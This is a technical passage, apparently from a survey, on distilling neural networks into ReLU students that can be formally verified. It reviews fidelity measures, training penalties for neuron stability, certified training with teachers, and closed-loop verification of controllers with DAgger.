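Since the teacher can supply an output for any input, the student's training data needs no labels and doesn't have to come from the teacher's training set. Hinton and colleagues found that reusing that set works well, but new inputs may be better for fidelity. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on the same half, the other half, or both. Students trained only on the other half matched the teacher more closely on test images than students that reused the teacher's half, though they were less accurate. This is likely because a teacher is confident and almost always right on its training images, so its outputs on them reveal little about how it behaves on other images.

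A student that will be verified over a region needs training on inputs from across that region. For example, a property might cover every image within 2 brightness levels of one photograph. The original data contains the photograph but almost certainly no other image in the region, so training on that data does not directly fit the student to the teacher anywhere else in the region. The verifier may then find a violation in the student that the teacher does not share, or prove that the student satisfies a property that the teacher violates.

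When the teacher has few inputs, the designer can query it throughout the region. An ACAS Xu aircraft network has five inputs, so a grid with ten values per input has 100,000 points, which is a modest training set. Each color image in the steering study supplies 30,000 inputs, too many for any grid to cover the region.

Random noise rarely moves a network's output far, so it doesn't solve the problem. One example is a function that adds up 30,000 pixel values, each of which may change by at most r. If every pixel changes by r in the same direction, the sum moves by 30,000r. If the changes are drawn uniformly at random between −r and r, most of them cancel and the sum typically moves by about 100r, which is 300 times less. Real networks aren't linear, but many are close enough to linear over a small region for this comparison to be a useful warning.

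Adversarial points are better for finding where the student and teacher disagree. The designer starts from an input in the region, follows the gradient of the difference between the two networks toward inputs where they disagree more, queries the teacher there, and adds the results to the training set. This search can miss the point of greatest disagreement, so some methods instead compute the worst-case difference and retrain on it. For a controller, the training inputs should also include the states that the student steers the system into.

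However, widening the training set can make the student worse. When Stanton and colleagues added random-noise images, or photographs of house numbers unrelated to the task, the student did worse on every measure over ordinary test images. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for two-class problems: a low-capacity student can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent, so examples beyond that part don't help. A small student should therefore train on the region covered by the properties to be verified, and not much beyond it.

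### Measures of what the student has lost

| Measure | What it computes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Share of test inputs where the student's class matches the label | Whether student and teacher make the same mistakes |
| Agreement | Share of test inputs where student and teacher choose the same class | Changes in the margin, and rare disagreements |
| Mean squared error, or mean KL divergence | Average gap between the outputs on test inputs | Large gaps on a small part of the region |
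| Largest difference | Greatest gap anywhere in the region | Nothing, but sampling gives only a lower bound on it |

A student's agreement with its teacher needs a baseline, because accuracy alone limits how much or how little two networks can agree. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained networks with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also measured how well each teacher agreed with a student distilled from a different teacher. In many cases, this other student agreed with the teacher nearly as well as the teacher's own student did.

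The gap between average and largest error matters most for verification. Suppose the input ranges from 0 to 1, and the teacher outputs 0 everywhere except for a triangular spike of height 1 on a base 0.001 wide. A ReLU network can produce this spike exactly, and a smooth network can produce a rounded version. If the student outputs 0 everywhere, the squared difference averages 1/3 over the base of the spike, so the mean squared error over the whole interval is 0.001/3, or about 0.00033. That is far below the limit of 0.01 in the steering study, but the largest error is 1. If an output above 0.5 means "unsafe", the student misclassifies every unsafe input as safe while agreeing with the teacher on 99.95% of all inputs.

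A test may not reveal even the small average error. The chance that 1,000 uniformly random test points all miss the spike is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, in which case the measured error is exactly zero. It takes about 4,600 points to bring that chance below 1%. The difference exceeds 0.9 only near the peak, on a tenth of the spike's base, so the chance that any of 1,000 points lands there is about 10%. If there is a second input and the spike is 0.001 wide in both directions, the spike covers one millionth of the region.

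The true mean squared error limits how common large differences are. If it is m, a difference of d or more can occur on at most a fraction m/d² of the inputs. In the example, differences of 0.5 or more can occupy at most 0.13% of the interval. But this limits only how often the student is badly wrong, and one bad input is enough to make a property false.

### Students that could match the teacher and did not

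In most of their 2021 experiments, Stanton and colleagues gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, or as one member of a teacher ensemble, and trained it only on the teacher's outputs. When the teacher was a single network, the student could in principle copy it perfectly.

For handwritten digits, the teacher was a small convolutional network trained on only 200 images, with about 85% accuracy. After training on 60,000 digit images and up to 700,000 other images of handwritten characters, the student chose the same class as the teacher on more than 99% of test images, including ones the teacher misclassified.

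On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers enlarged the training set with artificial images. Both were residual networks with 56 layers. With a small training set, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As the set grew, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate.

Stanton and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations. Doubling the student's depth added only two or three percentage points of agreement. With an ensemble of five networks as teacher, ordinary flips and crops of the training images gave 84.5% agreement, and the best of the more elaborate schemes, which blends pairs of images, gave 86%. Agreement was similar on other data. A single teacher and its student agreed on 85.5% of test images from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and on 86.5% of film reviews.

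The main cause was the training process. The students often failed to match the teacher even on the inputs they trained on, and with heavy image distortions this agreement fell as low as 60%. For a smaller network with 20 layers, agreement rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights in the blend, training settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%, which shows that a good set of weights existed but training from a random start did not reach it.

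That cure is not available to a ReLU student distilled from a smooth teacher, because it has no matching weights to copy. The digit experiment is more encouraging. Many networks that can be verified exactly have few inputs and simple tasks, and the designer can query their teachers almost without limit, so they may behave more like the digit classifiers than the photograph classifiers. Fidelity still needs to be measured on each new problem.

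### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's outputs and one on labels, using varying amounts of data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, the label-trained students reached 35% accuracy and the distilled ones 61%. The gain was larger where the student agreed more closely with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. This qualifies the earlier finding that fidelity and accuracy do not always rise together. Training on only the teacher's chosen class, without its probabilities, reduced the gain.

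How much of the agreement comes from distillation is a separate matter. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, compared distilled students with controls of the same architecture that never saw the teacher's outputs. The table gives the share of test predictions on which each differed from the teacher, for students with 90% of the training weight on the teacher's outputs:

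| Task | Student's size | Control trained on labels | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | Smaller than teacher | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | Smaller than teacher | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Spoken commands | Same as teacher | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| Shakespeare text | Half the teacher's width | 25.2% | 21.4% |
| Shakespeare text | Same as teacher | 24.6% | 18.2% |

In the best of these cases, distillation removed about a quarter of the disagreement, and on Tiny ImageNet it removed almost none. The Tiny ImageNet teacher had fitted its training images nearly perfectly, so its outputs on them were almost identical to the labels and gave the student little extra information. When Mason-Williams and colleagues used a teacher that was trained on distorted images and fitted its data less closely, disagreement was 13.6% for a distilled student of the same size, compared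 with 19.6% for the control.

Raising the temperature is the standard way to help a student learn more from an overconfident teacher, but the evidence conflicts. Stanton and colleagues got more faithful students at T = 4 than at T = 1, while Mason-Williams and colleagues report that higher temperatures significantly reduced how much transferred from teacher to student. A designer should probably try both low and high temperatures, and include inputs that the teacher has not seen.

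Very small students may gain nothing from distillation. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) distilled networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Across 30 pairs of teacher and student, distillation cut the KL divergence from the teacher by more than half on average. But a transformer student with 1,000 parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it. Students for exact verification can easily be this small. For example, a network with five inputs, two layers of 25 ReLUs and five outputs has about 930 parameters. However, the tasks and architectures differ too much to predict directly from this result how well such students would learn.

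How closely a student imitates its teacher also depends on what it is trained to match. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, distilled residual networks on a ten-class photograph dataset and found that students trained to match the teacher's internal features ended up closer to its output probabilities than students trained on its logits. Matching features could also help a ReLU student if some of its layers can be sensibly paired with the teacher's.

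None of these measures can replace another. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes cases where the student's error relative to the teacher falls but its error on the task does not. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that researchers should treat distillation as a lossy transformation and stop accepting a retained test score as the default evidence of success.

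### When the student's form is the limit

The logic-network study shows how much accuracy a student can lose when its form is restricted. Its students combine true-or-false values through two-input logic gates, and they learned from ordinary neural networks on 20 tabular datasets. The study reports accuracy averaged over the classes rather than agreement between student and teacher, but an accuracy gap sets a minimum on disagreement, because the two must differ wherever the teacher is right and the student is wrong.

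On a letter-recognition task, the teacher scored 97.0% and the best distilled student 75.5%, so they disagreed on at least 21.5% of inputs when each class is weighted equally. On the medical data set PDAC, the scores were 83.7% and 56.8%. Distillation helped greatly in some cases, raising accuracy on a liver-disease data set from 59.4% to 74.9%, but on a stroke data set every distilled version did worse than the logic network trained on labels alone.

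On a heart-disease data set, the best student reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 83.8%. The higher accuracy would be welcome if the student were going into service, but it means the student fails to imitate the teacher on at least 2.8% of inputs.

ReLU students are at less of a disadvantage than logic networks, because adding units can in principle bring them closer to a smooth teacher. Extra capacity does not reliably close the gap for logic networks.

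### Inherited errors and inherited robustness

Students learn their teachers' mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured agreement separately on inputs where the teacher was right and inputs where it was wrong. In the Shakespeare experiment with equal-sized networks, distillation raised agreement on the teacher's wrong predictions by up to 10 percentage points over the best control, and on its right predictions by just over 2. As they widened the student from a tenth of the teacher's width to the full width, the gain on wrong predictions grew more than fivefold and the gain on right ones about 2.4-fold. In another test, they altered the teacher to make a specific error, and the student copied it.

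Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety concern. Some of the asymmetry may arise because a control, like the teacher, usually gets the easy inputs right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise on them. The jet-tagging results are more reassuring about accuracy, since distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. On one group of jets, however, students trained alone did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled students toward the teacher's errors.

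If the student is used only to verify the teacher, it should reproduce the teacher's errors, because a student that corrects them will pass checks that the teacher would fail. The results on width suggest that this risk grows as the student shrinks, because small students fail to reproduce a larger share of the teacher's mistakes than of its correct behaviour.

There is less evidence on robustness. Hinton and colleagues trained their digit-recognition teacher on images shifted by up to two pixels, and its student benefited even though the student's own training set contained no shifted images. Stanton and colleagues found that, among students of ensembles, the most faithful was always the best calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities best matched how often it was right. Both results concern average behaviour on ordinary test images.

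Robustness to the worst small change in an input is harder to pass on, because the distillation loss compares outputs at training points and doesn't directly constrain them in between. In the spike example, the student is perfectly stable at inputs where the teacher's output jumps from 0 to 1 within an input distance of 0.0005. A student can also have a spike where the teacher is stable. A designer can check for both problems by running the same adversarial search on each network from the same inputs and comparing how much the outputs change.

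## Training students whose neurons are easy to verify

A student can imitate its teacher closely and still take too long to verify, because an imitation loss puts no limit on the number of unstable neurons. A designer can add a second term to the training objective:

L = L_imitate + λ·L_verify

L_imitate is an ordinary distillation loss, such as the KL divergence or the mean squared error. L_verify decreases as the student becomes easier to verify, and the weight λ controls how much fidelity the designer trades for easier verification.

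Researchers devised most of these verification terms for training on labels, without a teacher. Replacing the label loss with an imitation loss is easy, but the published results may not hold after the change. A network trained on labels can settle on any function that classifies the training data correctly, including one that happens to be easy to verify. A student has much less freedom because it must match the teacher's outputs, so the same penalty probably worsens its fit more.

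### The price of one stable neuron

Suppose a neuron in the student computes max(0, z), and z ranges from −0.2 to 1.0 over the input region. The neuron is unstable, so the MILP encoding needs a binary variable for it. Replacing the neuron with the linear function z + 0.1 removes the binary variable and changes the neuron's output by at most 0.1. For z between −0.2 and 0, the ReLU outputs 0 while the linear function rises from −0.1 to 0.1. For z above 0, the linear function is exactly 0.1 too high.

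Training can produce this line without changing the architecture. If the neuron's bias rises by 0.2, its input ranges from 0 to 1.2, so it is always active. The biases in the next layer can then subtract 0.1 from its output.

The maximum error in the neuron's output depends on where zero falls in its input range. For a range from l to u, making the neuron always active in this way gives a maximum error of |l|/2, and replacing it with the constant u/2 gives a maximum error of u/2. Here the two errors are 0.1 and 0.5. For a range from −1 to 1, both are 0.5.

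These errors can add up. If 50 such neurons feed one output through weights of size 0.2, the output can move by up to 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1. That could change the verdict on any property that holds by a margin of less than 1. Training can adjust other weights to compensate, so the actual error is usually smaller.

Raising the bias also moves the neuron's switching point to z = −0.2. This makes the neuron unstable in a second region, where z runs from −0.5 to −0.1 and the original neuron was stable. A designer should therefore compute the penalty over the regions that the properties cover.

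### Penalising unstable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, gave each neuron with bounds l and u the penalty

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative exactly when the bounds have opposite signs. For the neuron above, the product is −0.2 and the penalty is −0.66. The change of bias raises the product to 0 and lowers the penalty to −0.76. Bounds of 0.5 and 1.7 would lower the penalty to −0.95.

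At each training step, the method computes bounds for every neuron and adds the sum of their penalties to the loss. Raising the example neuron's bias lowers its penalty by about 0.45 per unit, so the penalty term tends to raise the bias during training. For a neuron with bounds of −3 and 3, the penalty is almost flat and has little effect on training. The method therefore acts mainly on neurons that are already close to stable, which are also the easiest to fix.

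The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast but overestimates the number of unstable neurons. A refined version overestimated the number by less than 0.4% in the first two layers of the digit networks and by less than 37% in the third. An overestimate is safe because the penalty still covers every truly unstable neuron.

Xiao and colleagues used labels and adversarial examples, with no teacher. They verified their networks with the exact MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, usually with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Before adding the stability penalty, they tried simpler measures on a classifier of handwritten digits, allowing changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel:

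| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| Removal of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Pruning of ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each, so its time is not strictly comparable. Even so, sparse weights accounted for most of the improvement and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points. The stability penalty then raised the proved share to 94.33% and cut the average time to 0.49 seconds. Xiao and colleagues describe their digit networks' accuracy as still state of the art. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they proved 45.93% of images robust to changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255. By 2026, the best figure for ReLU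 networks on that test was about 65%.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid computing bounds. They call a neuron consistent if its input has the same sign at an image x and at a nearby image x′. Training looks for the x′ at which the neurons are least consistent, then adjusts the weights to make them more consistent there:

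1. Pick a random x′ within the allowed distance of x.
2. Move x′ by several gradient steps that lower the consistency score.
3. Subtract the final score, times a weight β, from the ordinary classification loss.

Because a count of matching signs has no useful gradient, the score uses the cosine similarity between each layer's inputs at x and at x′, with more weight on smaller layers. It also subtracts the KL divergence between the network's outputs at the two points. Liu and colleagues used no teacher, and this term compares the network with itself, although it resembles a distillation loss.

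Cosine similarity only roughly measures whether signs match. If a layer's two neurons have inputs of 10 and 0.1 at one image and 10 and −0.1 at another, the similarity is 0.9998, yet the second neuron has switched from active to inactive. The search for x′ can also miss the worst point, so a high score doesn't prove that any neuron is stable, and the verifier still has to check.

Liu and colleagues trained digit classifiers for pixel changes of up to 0.3 and checked 1,000 images with α,β-CROWN, an exact verifier that combines fast bounds with branching on unstable neurons. The limit was 120 seconds per image. The smaller network in the table has 0.16 million parameters and the larger one 1.9 million:

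| Network and pixel change | Training | Test accuracy | Stable neurons | Proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 0.3 | Adversarial (TRADES) | 99.0% | 6.2% | 29.4% | 81 s |
| Smaller, 0.3 | Adversarial (Madry) | 98.2% | 40.7% | 35.5% | 64 s |
| Smaller, 0.3 | Stability penalty | 98.9% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 94 s |
| Smaller, 0.3 | Consistency | 98.8% | 47.8% | 60.1% | 48 s |
| Larger, 0.2 | Adversarial (TRADES) | 99.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% | 112 s |
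| Larger, 0.2 | Adversarial (Madry) | 99.3% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 113 s |
| Larger, 0.2 | Stability penalty | 99.3% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 113 s |
| Larger, 0.2 | Consistency | 99.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 68 s |

Consistency training clearly did best here, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The comparison with the stability penalty is less convincing, because in these runs the penalty left fewer stable neurons than adversarial training alone, so it was hardly working as intended. Xiao and colleagues had proved 80.68% of digit images robust to the same change of 0.3, in 2.78 seconds on average. Liu and colleagues may have used a weak setting of the penalty, or left out the sparsity measures that had mattered so much.

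Stable neurons also don't guarantee a proof. When Liu and colleagues tested the larger network with changes of 0.3, consistency training kept 52.5% of its neurons stable, but the verifier proved nothing within the time limit.

Combining methods sometimes helped a great deal. For the larger network with changes of 0.2, adding consistency to the stability penalty raised the proved share from 1.5% to 88.5% and lowered accuracy by half a point. But adding it to Madry's adversarial training on a third network, with 0.17 million parameters, lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and the share proved at changes of 0.1 by 11.2 points. An inaccurate network can have many stable neurons and still fail verification, because an input counts as proved only if the network classifies it correctly.

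### Simplifying a network after training

A designer can also make a network easier to verify after training it. In *VNN* (2024), Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar replace a ReLU network's weights with sparser ones, using a set of validation inputs to limit how much the network changes. The original network acts somewhat like a teacher, although the new network has the same architecture and the method uses no distillation loss.

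The method works through the layers in order. For each layer it solves a linear program that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases, which tends to set many of them to zero. On every validation input, the solution must satisfy these conditions:

- Each neuron in the layer keeps its original state, active or inactive.
- No neuron's output in the layer changes by more than a chosen tolerance.
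- The network still chooses the same class.

Fixing the states makes every ReLU linear on the validation inputs, so a linear program is enough. The designer can also require the chosen class to outscore the others by a set margin. The method then freezes the layer and moves on to the next.

Baninajjar and colleagues applied this to digit classifiers, with 200 images for validation and another 200 for testing. They set the tolerance to zero, so no neuron's output could change on the validation images. The table shows the share of test images proved robust by two verifiers, ERAN and SafeDeep:

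| Hidden layers | Pixel change | ERAN, before and after | SafeDeep, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 50 | 0.03 | 22.5%, 75.5% | 41%, 79.5% |
| 5 layers of 100 | 0.02 | 13.5%, 74.5% | 45%, 86% |
| 8 layers of 200 | 0.02 | 0.5%, 22% | 5.5%, 69% |

SafeDeep's average time on the largest of these networks fell from 325 to 140 seconds. Baninajjar and colleagues report that the sparse networks predict about as well as the originals. They also tested networks that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats, where sparsification multiplied the number of proofs by up to 24 and up to 34, respectively.

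Both verifiers over-approximate, so these gains don't show how much sparser weights would help an exact verifier. On the same sparse eight-layer network, SafeDeep verified 69% of images and ERAN verified 22%. Sparser weights should help an exact verifier too, as they did for Xiao and colleagues, but probably by a different amount.

The zero tolerance covers only 200 images, so it does not guarantee that the sparse network matches the original on other inputs. A neuron in the first layer has 784 weights and a bias, and 200 images are too few to determine that many numbers. For example, the pixels at the edge of a digit image are nearly always black. Their weights have no effect on the neuron's output for the validation images, so the program can set them to zero without violating the tolerance. The sparse network then cannot respond to changes in those pixels, although the original may. Some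 of the properties newly proved for the sparse network may therefore be false for the original.

A designer could apply the same method to a distilled student and require the student to choose the same class as the teacher on inputs from across the region. Baninajjar and colleagues didn't test this.

### Certified training with a teacher

Certified training penalises the bounds on a network's output, whereas the stability penalty acts on individual neurons. The bounds usually come from interval bound propagation (IBP). If a layer's inputs lie within r of a centre μ, its weighted sums lie within |W|r of Wμ + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval and repeats the process at the next layer.

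These bounds can be very loose. In the earlier two-neuron network, with output max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) and x between −1 and 2, IBP gives the first neuron the range 0 to 2 and the second 0 to 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 2. The real range is 0 to 1. Training against such bounds pushes the network towards weights that make the bounds tighter. Training with tighter bounding methods usually gives worse results, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites evidence that these methods make the loss less continuous and harder to optimise.

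The IBP loss is the classification loss computed from the worst margins that the bounds allow, so it is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The loss on an adversarial example is a lower bound on it. Recent methods combine the two losses, and two papers from 2026 also use a teacher.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values that enter its last layer. The method, CC-Dist, computes the student's features at an adversarial example and also bounds them with IBP. It mixes the two with a weight α to get a range for each feature, then penalises the squared distance between the teacher's feature and the farther end of that range. The classification part of the loss uses the same α.

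The teacher was an adversarially trained ReLU network with the same seven-layer architecture as the student. De Palma verified the students with an exact branch-and-bound verifier, allowing up to 600 seconds per image, and averaged six runs. In the table, the changes are in brightness levels out of 255:

| Images | Change | Accuracy, without and with teacher | Proved robust, without and with teacher |
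|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 79.83%, 81.59% | 63.51%, 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54.13%, 55.18% | 34.89%, 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 41.31%, 43.86% | 26.45%, 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1 | 26.41%, 28.62% | 13.56%, 14.12% |

The gains are modest but consistent, except that the difference in proofs for changes of 8 is within the noise. More proofs succeeded within the time limit for students with a teacher, but De Palma estimates that these students took 55% to 75% longer to verify than those without one.

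De Palma also tested networks with tanh units, which the exact verifier did not support. Using a teacher raised the share proved by CROWN, an over-approximating verifier, from 47.39% to 49.42%. Both teacher and student used tanh, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a tanh teacher trains a ReLU student. For changes of 2, the best weight for the teacher was lower with over-approximating verifiers than with the exact one.

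Two other results are less encouraging for verifying existing networks. When the teacher had ordinary rather than adversarial training, the student's proved share on CIFAR-10 was 62.52%, below the 63.50% of a comparable network trained without a teacher. On Tiny ImageNet, a teacher with a different architecture from the student's produced a worse student than a less accurate teacher with the same architecture. Many networks that have to be distilled into a ReLU student for verification differ from it in architecture and have had only ordinary training.

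*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses the teacher more simply. Its method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α)·KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x′) + α·(IBP loss of the student)

where x′ is an adversarial example for the student. The first term compares output probabilities, and only the second uses bounds. Teacher and student again share a seven-layer ReLU architecture, and the exact verifier is α,β-CROWN. "Under attack" in the table means the share of images still classified correctly after a standard set of adversarial attacks:

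| Images and change | Teacher: accuracy, under attack | Student: accuracy, under attack | Student: proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 99.5%, 99.0% | 99.3%, 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.4%, 93.8% | 98.9%, 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7%, 72.4% | 79.2%, 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6%, 42.0% | 53.7%, 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8%, 33.2% | 40.1%, 31.1% | 28.2% |

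The verifier verified none of the first ten images for any teacher, even with 1,000 seconds for each. For the students, it verified nearly every image that survived the attacks.

The two papers disagree about what the student should match. De Palma found that matching features worked better than matching outputs, with 64.60% of CIFAR-10 images proved against 63.65%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports the reverse, with a lead of 5.40 points for AD-CERT. But that lead is over the paper's own re-run of CC-Dist, which used a different teacher. Over De Palma's published figure for CC-Dist, the lead is 0.48 points, and CC-Dist's student is over 2 points more accurate on unaltered images. De Palma's output-matching loss also mixed in IBP bounds, which AD-CERT keeps separate, so the two papers didn't test quite the same thing.

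The AD-CERT experiments also show that plain distillation can fail badly at passing on robustness. A student trained to match the teacher only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was slightly more accurate than the teacher on such images. Under attack, however, its accuracy was 30.7% for changes of 2 and 0.5% for changes of 8, compared with the teacher's 72.4% and 42.5%. When training evaluated the student on adversarial examples instead, its accuracy under attack was 73.6% and 41.6%. None of these students was trained with an IBP term, so the difference comes from the choice of training inputs.

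### The same function in a harder form

Each of these methods can change the function the student computes, but how hard a network is to verify also depends on how its weights represent that function. ReluSplitter, a tool from the 2025 ASE software-engineering conference, makes a network harder to verify without changing its function.

A little algebra shows how this is possible. For any constant c,

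z = c + max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z)

Suppose a neuron's input ranges from 1 to 3. The neuron is always active, so it needs no binary variable. With c = 2, the right-hand side computes the same values using two ReLUs whose inputs range from −1 to 1, so both are unstable and each needs a binary variable. Doing this to ten such neurons adds twenty binary variables without changing any output in the region. An over-approximation also gets looser. At z = 2, it allows each new ReLU any value from 0 to 0.5, so the right-hand side could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 instead of exactly 2.

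Slow verification therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher's function is complicated. The student's weights may just make it slow to verify, and another student with equal fidelity may be much faster. Before raising λ, it takes little compute to train several students from different random starts and count the unstable neurons in each. Choosing the one with the fewest from among equally faithful students can speed up verification without reducing fidelity.

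### Flatter students and hidden faults

One objection to these penalties is that they favour flat functions, which are easy to verify but imitate the teacher poorly. Controller designers even penalise the slope directly, through the Lipschitz constant.

The accuracy figures support this objection for hard tasks, but mostly not for easy ones. On handwritten digits, sparsity lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, and the AD-CERT students were within 0.6 points of their teachers. On CIFAR-10, the gap between student and teacher was 9.5 points for changes of 2 and 19.9 points for changes of 8, so the two must disagree on at least that share of images.

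If the student itself will be deployed, the proofs may justify the lost accuracy. If it is a stand-in for the teacher, some of its proofs may also cover images on which the teacher fails. For changes of 8, the attacks broke the classification of 31.6% of images for the teacher but only 17.0% for the student. For changes of 2, the figures were 16.3% for the teacher and 10.8% for the student.

Two details of the loss contribute to this. The IBP term rewards the correct label, as the label term in ordinary distillation does. A designer who wants a faithful stand-in for the teacher could use the teacher's class instead. The imitation term trains the student's output at x′ to match the teacher's output at x, which rewards flatness even if the teacher's output changes between the two points.

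De Palma tested a more faithful target for CC-Dist, the teacher's features at x′. On CIFAR-10, this target lowered the proved share by less than half a point, from 64.60% to 64.15% for changes of 2 and from 35.52% to 35.04% for changes of 8. His teachers were adversarially trained, so their features probably changed little between x and x′. The drop would likely be larger with an ordinary teacher, because the student would have to reproduce the sharp changes that make the teacher hard to verify.

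## Distilling neural controllers for closed-loop verification

A controller reads the state of a physical system, such as a car's position and heading, and outputs an action that moves the system into its next state. Its output therefore affects its next input, unlike a classifier's. The controller and the system form a closed loop, and the properties that matter most usually concern the whole loop. For example, Reluplex proved facts about single advisories from the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, but did not prove that aircraft following the advisories stay apart.

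A yearly comparison of closed-loop verifiers, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), includes a related property. Nine ReLU networks output advice for a pilot once a second on whether to climb or descend, and the aircraft must be more than 100 feet above or below an intruder at each of the next ten seconds. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools prove the property if the pilot always responds with the middle of the allowed accelerations, but they find a violation with the same networks if the pilot responds with the worst one.

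### Reachable sets and the Lipschitz constant

The controller κ maps the state x to a control input κ(x), and the function f, which describes the system's motion over one step, gives the next state f(x, κ(x)). The reachable set at step t contains every state the system can reach in t steps from a given set of starting states. A typical "reach-avoid" property requires these sets to avoid all unsafe states and the last set to lie inside a target.

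If f is linear and κ is a ReLU network, a MILP can represent the loop exactly by including one copy of the network per step. A network with 40 ReLUs, run for 40 steps, could need 1,600 binary variables. But most vehicles have curved dynamics, which a MILP cannot represent exactly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, calls exact computation of the next reachable set generally intractable for nonlinear dynamics and neural controllers. Closed-loop tools therefore over-approximate each set and start the next step from the result, so any excess carries forward and can grow.

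The growth depends partly on the controller's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast its output can change per unit change of input. Suppose the next state is x + 0.1u and the controller's action is u = −Lx. Each step multiplies the true state by 1 − 0.1L. A crude tool might know only that x lies between −w and w and that u lies between −Lw and Lw. It would combine the worst cases and multiply w by 1 + 0.1L. Starting from ±0.1, ten steps give:

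| L | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.035 | ±0.26 |
| 5 | ±0.0001 | ±5.8 |

The controller with L = 5 is much better at holding the state near zero, and much harder to verify this way.

Better tools keep track of how the action depends on the state. They approximate the controller by a polynomial and bound the remaining error, so only that error adds slack. A tool called ReachNN compares the two at sample points on a grid and uses the Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps between points. Its error bound is

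L·√(Σⱼ (wⱼ/pⱼ)²) + (largest difference at the sample points)

where wⱼ is the width of the current box of states in dimension j and pⱼ is the number of divisions in that dimension. If L doubles, the tool needs twice as many divisions in every dimension to keep the first term the same. With three state variables, that means eight times as many sample points.

### Training on the states that the student reaches

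A student trained only on the teacher's runs can fail once it takes control. Suppose the teacher always keeps a car within 10 centimetres of the centre of its lane. Its runs contain no examples of a car half a metre off centre, so the training data does not determine the student's action there. A few small errors by the student can move the car that far, and its next action may move the car further out.

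DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", addresses this by collecting states while the student is at least partly in control. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the loop as follows:

1. Run a mixture of the two controllers, with weight β on the teacher and 1 − β on the student.
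2. Label every state in the run with the action the teacher would have taken there.
3. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new student on the whole collection, and repeat.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert. A neural teacher makes the second step much easier than a human does, because it can label any number of states with little computation.

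*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses an identity that explains why the states the student visits matter. The loss in a state is the value lost by taking the student's action there and following the teacher afterwards. The average loss over the states the student visits, multiplied by the number of steps, equals the student's total shortfall in performance relative to the teacher. This equality does not generally hold when the loss is averaged over the teacher's states.

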